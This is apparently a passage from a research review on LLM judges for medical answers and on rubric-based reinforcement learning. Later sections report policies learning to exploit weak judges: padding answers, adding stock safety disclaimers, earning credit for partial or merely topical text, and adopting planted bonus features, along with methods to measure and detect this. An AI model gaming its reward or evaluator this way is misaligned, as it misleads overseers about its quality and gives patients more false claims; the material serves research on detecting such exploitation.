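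When a judge favours answers from its own model family, the effect on training depends on where the answers come from. In GRPO, all the answers in a group come from one policy, so a uniform bonus for that policy's family cancels out. In a preference set that mixes answers from several models, such as UltraMedical, the bonus can decide close pairs. Li and colleagues describe a form of this bias that is harder to remove. A judge and a policy from the same family may share a gap in their knowledge, so the judge accepts errors it cannot recognise. This bonus does not cancel out in GRPO, because only the answers containing those errors receive it.

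The usual remedy is to use a judge from another provider. In Afrasyab's sample, excluding the vote of the answer's own provider gave a kappa of 0.39 with the stricter clinician, compared with 0.30 for the two-vote rule. But requiring three votes out of four, with no exclusion, also gave 0.39, so the exclusion may have helped only by making the panel stricter.

### The same verdict for different reasons

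A model judge can reach the same verdict as a clinician for the wrong reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Llama 3.3-70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini judge whether answers were complete. One of its two datasets, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed what each answer left out and how much harm the omission could do. The other dataset has 1,281 HealthBench answers, and its reference standard is weaker because GPT-4.1 decided which of the physicians' criteria each answer met.

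The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

One of these results is directly relevant to rubric rewards. A model wrote a checklist for each MedExpert question, using the two most similar HealthBench questions as examples, and the judge marked each item as met or not met. All three judges had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51. ORBIT generates its training criteria in a similar way, though with more examples and a different model.

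DeLucia and colleagues then compared the reasons given in 8,725 cases where a judge and a clinician both rated an answer "incomplete". The judge identified the clinician's concern in 24.6% of cases, the concerns partly overlapped in 45.2%, and they were entirely different in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge cited a missing list of symptoms that should make the patient stop exercising and conditions that rule out lifting.

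A policy trained on this judge's scores would add the list and score higher, but still leave out the warning. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 Mini sorted the reasons after the researchers had labelled a few examples by hand.

Most wrong "incomplete" verdicts occurred because the judge required information that the clinician considered optional. In most wrong "complete" verdicts, the judge showed no sign of detecting the clinician's concern.

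Adding clinician-labelled examples to the prompt mainly made the judges flag more answers. On HealthBench, with a three-point scale, the examples raised GPT-5 Mini's F1 for incomplete answers from 0.54 to 0.67, while its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Llama improved on both measures (F1 from 0.07 to 0.61, AUC from 0.53 to 0.63), so DeLucia and colleagues' statement that AUC stayed flat in all cases is too strong. With examples, judges missed fewer omissions but more often dismissed as unimportant the ones they found.

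### Evasion and uncertainty

A judge may also fail to use a label that clinicians consider necessary. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 emergency consultations in which a model playing a patient pressed for an unnecessary scan, antibiotic or opioid over ten exchanges. Nineteen models played the doctor. Three judge models classified each conversation by majority vote, according to whether the doctor gave in, refused appropriately, refused badly, or avoided the request without giving clear guidance.

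Two physicians classified 95 of the conversations. The panel agreed with each physician on whether the doctor had given in (kappa 0.957 and 0.936) at least as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (0.936). One physician labelled 5.3% of the conversations as avoidance and the other labelled 10.5%, but the panel labelled none.

This was partly a result of the voting rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash, voting alone, would have labelled 7.4% as avoidance, but GPT-4o mini and Grok-4 Fast never used the label and outvoted it every time. The panel also labelled more conversations as appropriate refusals (55.8%) than either physician did (49.5% and 44.2%), so it probably counted most of the evasive conversations as appropriate. Peng and colleagues point out that this does not affect their main result, the rate of giving in. If the panel's labels were used as a training reward, though, a policy would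 earn the same reward for avoiding the question as for explaining why the patient doesn't need a scan.

The German study found that model judges rarely flag uncertainty about their verdicts. Physicians and models could both abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge closest to the physicians, gave a definite label to all 19,000 answers, but in a sample of 200 questions it contradicted the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the answers it rated.

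Some of this difference is reasonable, because most of the physicians were neurologists and a model with broad medical knowledge has less need to abstain on questions about other specialties. The two smallest models abstained most (6.4% and 4.2%) but agreed least with the physicians, and their abstentions did not rise steadily with difficulty. Philipp and colleagues call for more work on when a judge should defer to a physician. Most of these judges abstained so rarely that a developer who relied on abstentions to remove uncertain cases from training would remove almost none.

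### Errors across three forms of judgement

Most studies test judges in one format. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested them in three formats, using German documents from a university hospital. Experts had already judged the same texts. All six models were open-weight because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers.

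The table shows the range of agreement across the judges and prompts, measured by Gwet's coefficient. Like kappa, this coefficient corrects for chance agreement, but it is less sensitive to one label being very common. For the last column, Pakull and colleagues chose for each format a judge and prompt that matched the experts well.

| Format | Texts | Agreement with experts | Effect of replacing the experts with the chosen judge |
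|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for single texts | Summaries of medical reports and nursing notes | 0.62–0.87 | 57.2% of ratings changed |
| Pairwise comparison | Two discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model | 0.20–0.50 | 41.7% of winners changed |
| Pass or fail | Sections of letters to cancer patients | 0.52–0.88 | 10% of major or critical errors missed |

The audit tested each format on different texts, so the pairwise results may be worse partly because discharge summaries are harder to judge. It still shows that a good result in one format is no evidence of a good result in another.

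Single scores from the chosen judge, GPT-OSS-120B, were 1.31 points too high for succinctness and 0.66 too high for accuracy on report summaries, but 0.48 too low for thoroughness. On nursing summaries, the judge again overrated accuracy (by 0.56) and underrated thoroughness (by 1.05). It overrated the succinctness of nearly every report summary, so it probably gave high scores regardless of length. If so, this criterion would give a policy little reason to write shorter summaries.

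In the pairwise test, experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. GPT-OSS-120B chose the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model's in 33.7%, with no ties. Pakull and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's preference for the surface features of model writing. However, random error would produce the same totals if the judge split the ties evenly and flipped 29% of the experts' other verdicts.

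They also report that when they changed the order of the summaries, judges switched towards the model's summary far more often than towards the human one. That could simply be an order effect, because judges chose the human-written summary more often when it came first. Moving it to second place would lose it votes even if the judges had no preference between human and model writing.

Better evidence comes from outside medicine. The review *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4 judge that scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even when people preferred the human version.

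The order effect itself is well supported. Reversing the order changed between 17% and 34% of each judge's votes. The effect was largest in MedGemma, the only medical model in the test, whose accuracy was 54% when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did for PaLM 2, cancels a simple preference for position. It also doubles the number of judgements, and if the judge gives only a winner, every pair with conflicting votes becomes a tie, which for MedGemma would be a third of the data.

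In the pass-or-fail test, judges caught from 13% to 90% of the errors that experts considered major or critical. The judge that caught 90% also had the lowest overall agreement because it raised many false alarms, which are especially harmful under a safety veto like ProMedical's. The reasoning version of the same model was more precise, but with the same prompt it caught only 62%.

Changing the prompt did not reliably reduce errors. Detailed rules for each criterion increased every model's scoring error, possibly because they interfered with what the models had already learned about words such as "accurate". Examples of expert judgements raised pairwise accuracy for all six models, by 14 points for GPT-OSS-120B, but their effect on error detection ranged from a gain of 17 points to a loss of 15. No prompt improved any model's performance in all three formats. Genovese and colleagues report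 that rules had the opposite effect in a study by Krolik and colleagues, where a GPT-4o judge's average error on medical answers fell from 1.20 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 3, after the researchers added examples and then guidelines. Developers would have to test each new prompt on its intended task.

### Length, fluency and altered facts

Medical evidence that judges favour long answers is mostly indirect. Pakull and colleagues note that overrating succinctness and underrating thoroughness fits the length bias known from general-purpose judges, but they did not compare long and short texts with the same content. The radiology experiments with GREEN give more direct evidence, since reports got longer as their GREEN scores rose. By contrast, DeLucia and colleagues cite a general benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, judging with question-specific rubrics, showed no bias towards long answers.

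Long rubrics favour longer answers even when the judge applies them perfectly. Correcting the score for length, as LC-GREEN and HealthBench Professional do, addresses both this effect and any length bias in the judge.

Evidence conflicts on whether judges favour fluency over accuracy. Li and colleagues cite studies in which judges rewarded fluent but inaccurate text, or mistook tidy organisation for completeness and a confident tone for credibility. But a judge penalised fluent errors heavily in a test reported in *DongYuan* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system combining Chinese and Western medicine. The test used two rewritten versions of expert-approved answers. One kept the medical content, and the other was equally fluent but changed important facts or relationships. The judge's average score was 38.3% lower for the altered version, and its score for freedom from hallucination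 was 47.0% lower. A judge that scored only fluency would have rated the two versions about the same, though the average can hide individual pairs in which the altered answer won.

Diekmann and colleagues tested five open models as judges on 35 answers that sounded plausible but contradicted medical consensus. The judges flagged almost all of them. On ordinary answers, the same judges matched experts' labels for missing content only 68% of the time on average, so omissions seem harder to detect than contradictions.

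*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on open-ended answers with those of medical experts and found a kappa of 0.649. The disagreements came mainly from differing views of correctness and from language problems such as clumsy Polish and wrong terminology. If a judge ignores wrong terminology, a policy trained on its verdicts would not be penalized for using it. Being too strict about grammar could also lead a judge to reject sound advice.

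Small factual changes are hard for people as well as models to spot. The fall in Claude Opus 4.6's kappa from 0.78 to 0.24, which Li and colleagues cite, comes from *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*. The task was to check whether 1,786 medical concepts in simulated patients' conversations matched the patients' profiles. The researchers had subtly altered 292 of the concepts.

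| Concepts | Two human annotators (kappa) | Judge and humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,786 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| The 292 altered ones | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Human agreement fell almost as far, so most of the drop reflects the difficulty of the altered concepts rather than a weakness specific to the judge. F1 scores on these concepts were nearly equal, at 0.76 between humans and 0.77 between the judge and humans. The judge was weaker at finding details with no basis in the profile, such as a passing mention of ibuprofen. It identified 76 of these, while the annotators identified 109, and its F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.75 between humans.

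### Mixed panels and retrieved evidence

Outside medicine, panels of different models have worked well. Genovese and colleagues describe a panel of three smaller models that reached a kappa of 0.906 with human verdicts on a trivia test, compared with 0.841 for GPT-4 alone. Panels have helped much less in medicine. Philipp and colleagues tried every combination of three, five or seven judges from a pool of seven. The best panel raised kappa by only 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they chose that panel using the same 200 questions on which they measured its kappa. Pakull and colleagues found no measurable benefit from their panel.

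Voting removes errors that judges make independently but not errors they share, and in the Rwandan study judges agreed with each other far more than with clinicians. The missing avoidance label in SycoEval-EM shows that voting can also remove a correct minority view. Developers who want a panel to catch rare faults may do better to flag an answer when even one judge votes to flag it, though this will cause more false alarms.

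Retrieving evidence has worked better, at least for checking facts. VeriFact, another system in Genovese and colleagues' review, splits a hospital summary into separate statements and searches the patient's record for facts that support or contradict each one. When each statement was a whole sentence, its best version agreed with the labels clinicians had settled on for 92.7% of statements. Its performance improved as it retrieved more facts.

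VeriFact still erred in one direction, often labelling clinicians' own statements "Not Supported" because they mentioned details missing from the record. Clinicians may know such details from seeing the patient, so the statements it penalised could well be true. The cause was a gap in the reference material, as with the radiology reports that leave out visible findings, and retrieving more of the same record would not fill it.

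## What happens when a medical model is trained against a judge, 2025–2026

Most tests of LLM judges use ordinary answers, but a model in training moves towards whatever its judge rewards, including answers the judge rewards by mistake. Researchers need a second assessment, not used in training, to find out whether a higher reward means better medical answers.

### Infertility treatment scored by a program

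In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with clinicians' opinions. They trained OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, on 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. For each patient, the model had to explain its reasoning and make five decisions: the type of infertility, the initial diagnosis, the treatment (one of 11), the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries (one of 12), and the starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone used to stimulate them.

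The reward did not come from an LLM judge. A program compared four of the five decisions with the patient's chart:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

The first three terms are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The dose term is 1 if the dose is within 25 international units of the charted dose, 0.5 if it is within 50, and 0 beyond that. The initial diagnosis and the reasoning earn no points. A plan with the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units too high would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6.

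The team first fine-tuned the model on the charted decisions and on reasoning that ChatGPT-4o had written for those decisions, then trained it further with GRPO. In the table, the automatic scores come from 821 test patients. The last four rows come from two specialists who reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written each response.

| Measure | Fine-tuned only | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
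| Infertility type correct | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Treatment correct | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Regimen correct | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Average dose error | 43.9 units | 44.9 units |
| Initial diagnosis fully correct (not rewarded) | 16.1% | 20.3% |
| Specialists' rating of reasoning (out of 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Specialists' rating of feasibility (out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Answers with a hallucination | 18.5% | 15.0% |
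| Chosen as the best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The specialists chose the plan from the patient's chart in the remaining 22.6% of cases. Liu and colleagues call the overall pattern an "alignment paradox", in which training improves the automatic scores but clinicians trust the model less.

The evidence that clinicians preferred the fine-tuned model is weak. The preprint reported significant differences in reasoning and feasibility, with adjusted p-values of 0.048 and 0.045. In the version published in September 2026, Liu and colleagues used a different test and a stricter correction, which gave 0.07 and 0.06, and they now describe the finding as exploratory. Both specialists co-authored the paper. Their ratings agreed barely more than expected by chance (weighted kappa 0.05), partly because most ratings were a 4. One specialist preferred the fine-tuned model to the GRPO model in 77.5% of direct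 comparisons and the other in only 54%, so most of the preference came from one person.

The automatic results are no stronger. Average accuracy on the three categorical decisions rose only from 76.7% to 77.1%, and the gain in choosing the treatment was not significant after correction (p = 0.12). Of the four decisions that the program rewarded, one improved, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse. The initial diagnosis, which was not rewarded, improved most. GRPO had barely raised the reward, so this is a poor example of reward hacking.

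The specialists' feasibility ratings barely depended on whether the plan matched the chart, a less prominent result that matters more for the choice of reward. The fine-tuned model's plans averaged 4.23 when the dose was exactly right and 4.19 when it was wrong, and getting the regimen or treatment right changed the average by at most 0.07. The specialists may have thought several plans were acceptable for the same patient, or they may have mainly rated how coherent the text was. Either way, a policy could match the chart much more often without these specialists rating its plans higher.

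Liu and colleagues also trained a model with DPO, using the charted plan as the preferred answer and the fine-tuned model's own plan as the rejected one. In about 300 of the 1,678 cases, the model's plan had the right treatment and regimen, so the model could learn little about either decision from those pairs. After one pass through the data, the share of initial diagnoses that were at least partly correct fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. With a second pass, accuracy in choosing the treatment fell from 75% to 12%. They suggest that the two plans in each pair shared so much text that the useful signal was diluted.

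### Scale AI's experiment

A much clearer test came in May 2026 from the company that had introduced rubric rewards to medicine the year before. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with a weak judge and with a strong one, and had other models rescore its answers throughout training.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 12,519 medical questions with model-written criteria from RubricHub, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and five passes through the data. Two further runs used science questions. All four runs used the same settings except for the questions and the judge.

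The researchers chose the judges by comparing several candidates with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The candidates and the panel checked the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical questions, and the panel's majority verdict on each criterion counted as correct. In a separate test, the researchers compared the models' verdicts with medical experts' labels.

| Judge | Agreement with panel | Wrongly marked "met" | Wrongly marked "not met" | Macro F1 with medical experts |
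|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.802 |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (not used) | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | – |

*Rubrics as Rewards* took its rewards from GPT-4o-mini, and ORBIT's main judge was a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen model wrongly credited more than a third of all criteria here. ORBIT's judge may have done better with its own prompt and criteria, but this error rate is a reason to be careful with results from that judge.

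The weak and strong judges differ by only four points of macro F1 in the last column. A developer who had only this test might well pick GPT-4o-mini, which is much cheaper to run. The agreement figures also make the weak judge look better than it was. The panel found that the untrained policy met only about 29% of the criteria. If that share also holds for the 1,000 questions in the table, GPT-4o-mini marked about 33% of the criteria as met before training began, and nearly a third of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about a sixth for GPT-OSS-120B.

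The panel's members scored between 0.797 and 0.809 against the medical experts, no better than the strong training judge. They are useful as a check because they are different models, made by three different companies, and had no influence on the rewards. The experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so nobody tested the panel on answers from a policy trained against a judge.

### Counting credits that the panel rejects

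A rising reward can reflect real improvement, exploitation of the judge's mistakes, or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and the researchers found the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

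$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, *N_t* is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint *t*, and *J_t* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over every criterion for every question. The invented example below has four criteria for the parent with the feverish infant.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before → now | Panel members who accept it | Counts as |
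|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the emergency signs | 5 | not met → met | 0 of 3 | new and wrong |
| Asks the baby's age | 3 | not met → met | 3 of 3 | new and right |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | not met → met | 1 of 3 | new, not counted as wrong |
| Suggests offering fluids | 1 | met → met | 0 of 3 | not new |

The new credits have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects credits worth 5, so the exploitation rate is 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this rate as a lower bound because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. The credit for the third criterion is therefore not counted as wrong, although two of the three reject it.

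| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's scores rose throughout the medical run, but the panel's score for the same answers rose from 24.6% to 37.9% at step 250, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450. By the end, about two-thirds of the newly earned credits were for things the panel unanimously agreed the answer did not do. Training against even a weak judge therefore improved the policy a good deal at first, but the later training was wasted or slightly harmful.

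The weak judge explains the rising rate better than the order in which a policy learns the criteria. A policy learns the easy criteria first, so the remaining ones may be those it cannot really meet, and a new credit for one of them is more likely to be a mistake. But the policy trained with the strong judge should also have learned the easy criteria first, and its rate stayed flat.

A larger policy did not help. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as the 7-billion-parameter policy had, though they reached higher panel scores. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they cannot say how much results would vary between runs, although the weak-judge runs all moved in the same direction. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also trained on medical and science rubrics and graded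 the answers with both the training judge and a stronger one. It too found a policy learning to satisfy its judge without writing better answers.

HealthBench provides a check with criteria that physicians wrote. GPT-4.1 graded both medical policies on the same 1,000 conversations every 50 steps.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
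| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and all five later measurements were lower. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but their own figures give 19%. With the strong judge, the score levelled off from about step 300. The two curves are almost the same for the first 100 steps, so a short trial run would have shown little wrong with the weak judge.

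### Three kinds of wrong credit

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and wrote a sentence on why the judge had made the mistake. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Text that wrongly earns the credit |
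|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is enough | 36.0% | Advises offering fluids and checking for wet nappies | "Offer plenty of fluids." |
| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | States that aspirin is unsafe for children | "You can give infant paracetamol." |
| The right topic counts as the right claim | 29.4% | States that a baby under three months with a fever needs to be seen urgently | "Fever in babies can sometimes be serious." |

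Most errors of the first type involved a criterion with two requirements and an answer that met only one. This was the most common mistake even though the grading prompt told every judge to return "false" if any part of a criterion was missing. Compound criteria had already caused problems in HealthBench Professional.

All three types reward text that sounds relevant but gives less information than the criterion requires. In the last example, the credited sentence is true, so a judge looking for false statements would not flag it, but a parent who reads it still does not know that the baby needs to be seen urgently.

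GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of error made up nearly the same shares for both judges, and those shares hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the weaknesses belong to rubric checking in general rather than to one model. During training, the policy produced more of the kinds of text that the judge had wrongly accepted from the start, and it seems not to have developed new ways to exploit the judge. Errors found in a small sample before training therefore give developers a fair guide to what the policy will exploit. However, only models sorted the errors into types, and two of them came from the same company as both training judges.

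Imprecise matching is also a problem in diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward based on whether a model's list of diagnoses matches the correct one. Models learned to add rare diseases to the list for every case, which raised the chance of a match. They could also earn credit for diagnoses broad enough to fit many diseases, because the checking model tended to accept them. For example, "autoimmune disorder" is correct for a patient with lupus, but it would not tell a doctor how to treat her.

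### A stopping signal without a judge

Measuring the exploitation rate requires verdicts from three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how far the policy's normal answers are from those it would write if it could see the rubrics.

The calculation has three steps. The policy first writes 10 answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. It then computes how probable each of those answers is with the rubric in view and without it. Finally, the researchers subtract one average log-probability per token from the other:

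$$\Delta_t = \text{average of}\;\left[\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)}{|y|} - \frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x, \text{rubric})}{|y|}\right]$$

Here *y* is an answer written with the rubric in view, and |*y*| is its length in tokens. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the figure without the rubric to −0.6 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.1. The policy now tends to write such answers without being shown the rubric, which it previously needed.

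The signal works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good, and the panel's scores suggest they did. With the criteria in the prompt, the untrained medical policy scored 75%, and later checkpoints of the weak-judge run scored 79–83%. Without them, the untrained policy scored about 25%. Some of this advantage comes from copying, because many criteria state the fact that an answer should include. Even so, the scores show that the model could meet many of the criteria before training. Training without the rubric in the prompt never raised the score above 38%.

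In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). High correlations are partly expected, because both measures improve early in any successful run. The timing of the peak is a harder test, and in every run the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of each run, whether or not the answers were still improving.

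In the three weak-judge medical runs, which used policies of different sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have given a checkpoint within 0.13 points of the best one on the panel's score. Stopping when the training judge's score peaked would have given a checkpoint 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. The improvement is small, but it requires no extra judge. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one helped more, adding about 4 points on HealthBench by step 450.

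The gap also depends on the rubric to define a good answer. If the criteria leave out something important, an answer written to satisfy them will leave it out too, and the gap will still approach zero.

### Better rubric scores and worse answers

The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B looks successful on three measures. Its judge and the panel largely agreed, its exploitation rate was low, and its HealthBench score rose by 10 points. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the policy's answers to 500 medical questions with the untrained model's, once with the rubrics and once without.

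With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. By majority vote and excluding ties, the trained model's answer won with the rubrics but lost without them on 304 of 432 questions.

In the comparison without rubrics, each panel member read the two answers in both orders and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

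| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved after training. The model's average score for factual correctness fell from about 5 to about 4 on the panel's scale, where a 5 means one or two minor errors and a 3 means three or four incorrect claims. ORBIT's policy had changed in a similar way, with large gains in completeness on HealthBench and a fall in communication quality.

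Overall quality fell after training with either judge, but by less than half as much with the strong one. In a comparison of the four runs that appears to use GPT-5.4's ratings alone, quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. For science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

The instructions for the second comparison weaken the result somewhat. The panel was told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Conciseness was also one of the five qualities. Because the trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's, a prompt with a different emphasis might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. But all three panel members rated the trained model lower on factual correctness, and a different prompt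 would probably not have reversed that.

The same model judges reached opposite conclusions with and without a rubric. No clinician rated either model's answers, so the comparison doesn't show which conclusion doctors would share. Model judges have also assessed some of these qualities poorly elsewhere. In the German hospital audit by Pakull and colleagues, for instance, GPT-OSS-120B overrated the accuracy and succinctness of summaries.

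### What the criteria ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 questions, about 26 per question, as presence criteria (something to include) or absence criteria (something to avoid).

| Type of criterion | Share of total weight | Met by untrained model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, all | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
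| – states a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| – includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Absence, all | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| – contains no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| – avoids a specific fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fitted neither group. The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Adding more text is therefore nearly always worth trying for the policy. A reply to the parent with the feverish infant might gain points by adding sections on teething, vaccination and the causes of fever, and no criterion would penalise it for pushing the advice to go to hospital into the sixth paragraph.

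Safety disclaimers show the largest gain, 35 points. They are among the easiest criteria to meet, since the same sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any answer. The safety rating the panel gave without the rubric fell slightly over the same training.

There were too few criteria on incorrect statements to keep the policy from adding doubtful claims, and their all-or-nothing form may have weakened them further. An answer fails a criterion that requires no errors as soon as it contains one, and a second or third error adds no further penalty. The untrained model already failed these criteria nearly two-thirds of the time by weight, so for most questions the policy risked little reward by adding another doubtful claim.

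The answers changed as this explanation predicts, growing from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each question's answers across eight checkpoints. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01). The policy was apparently no more likely to get each claim wrong than before, but it made many more claims, so a patient would read more false statements in total. Meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length.

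These are correlations from a single training run, and Mahmoud and colleagues say they do not establish a cause. The answers could have grown longer for some other reason and met more presence criteria as a result. The results on HealthBench questions raise further doubt. The trained model's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points on these questions, and its factual correctness by 0.42. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, of which 76.1% by weight reward presence and 22.5% absence. But the model never trained on those criteria, and the panel did not see them when it gave these ratings, so the balance of the criteria cannot explain why the answers deteriorated less. A likelier reason is that the answers to HealthBench questions grew less, to 1.7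 times their original length. Testing whether the imbalance causes the decline would require a second training run with more weight on absence criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to later work.

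## Attempts to make the reward harder to exploit, 2026

Scale AI's experiment with rubric rewards found that judges gave credit for things an answer did not do, and that the rubrics rewarded added material far more than they penalised errors. Between June and October 2026, several groups proposed remedies for these faults, and one group built a tool that detects exploitation from training logs. Others replaced part of the judgement with a check against a fixed source, such as a list of herbs that must not be combined.

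### Detecting exploitation in training logs

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows the true quality of each answer or the step at which the policy starts to exploit its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a known weakness in the reward:

$$r = J + \alpha b$$

*J* is an ordinary rubric score from an LLM judge. *b* is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if not. The feature was particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The main runs used α = 0.5. Because *J* excludes the bonus, the researchers could see whether *J* was still rising along with *r*.

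They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and, separately, on general instructions, with one planted feature per run. The policy exploited the feature in six of the eight runs. The table shows the three HealthBench runs where this happened and one run without a planted feature. The untrained model scored 42.8.

| Planted feature | Step at which hacking began | Detection agent's estimate | HealthBench score after training |
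|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 91 | 86 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 454 | 36.1 |

The policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. In the first 60 steps, the odds of containing self-praise were 0.57 times as high for good answers as for the rest, and the odds of containing blessing phrases were 1.02 times as high. Training on quality therefore discouraged self-praise at first but had little effect on blessing phrases. The general-instruction runs showed the same order. By this reasoning, a medical policy should exploit length early, because answers that meet many criteria are usually long.

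The detection agent is a language model with analysis tools. It can access only the questions, answers, scores and rubrics from each step, which a developer would normally have. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version's estimate was within seven steps of the true start in all three HealthBench runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed all three.

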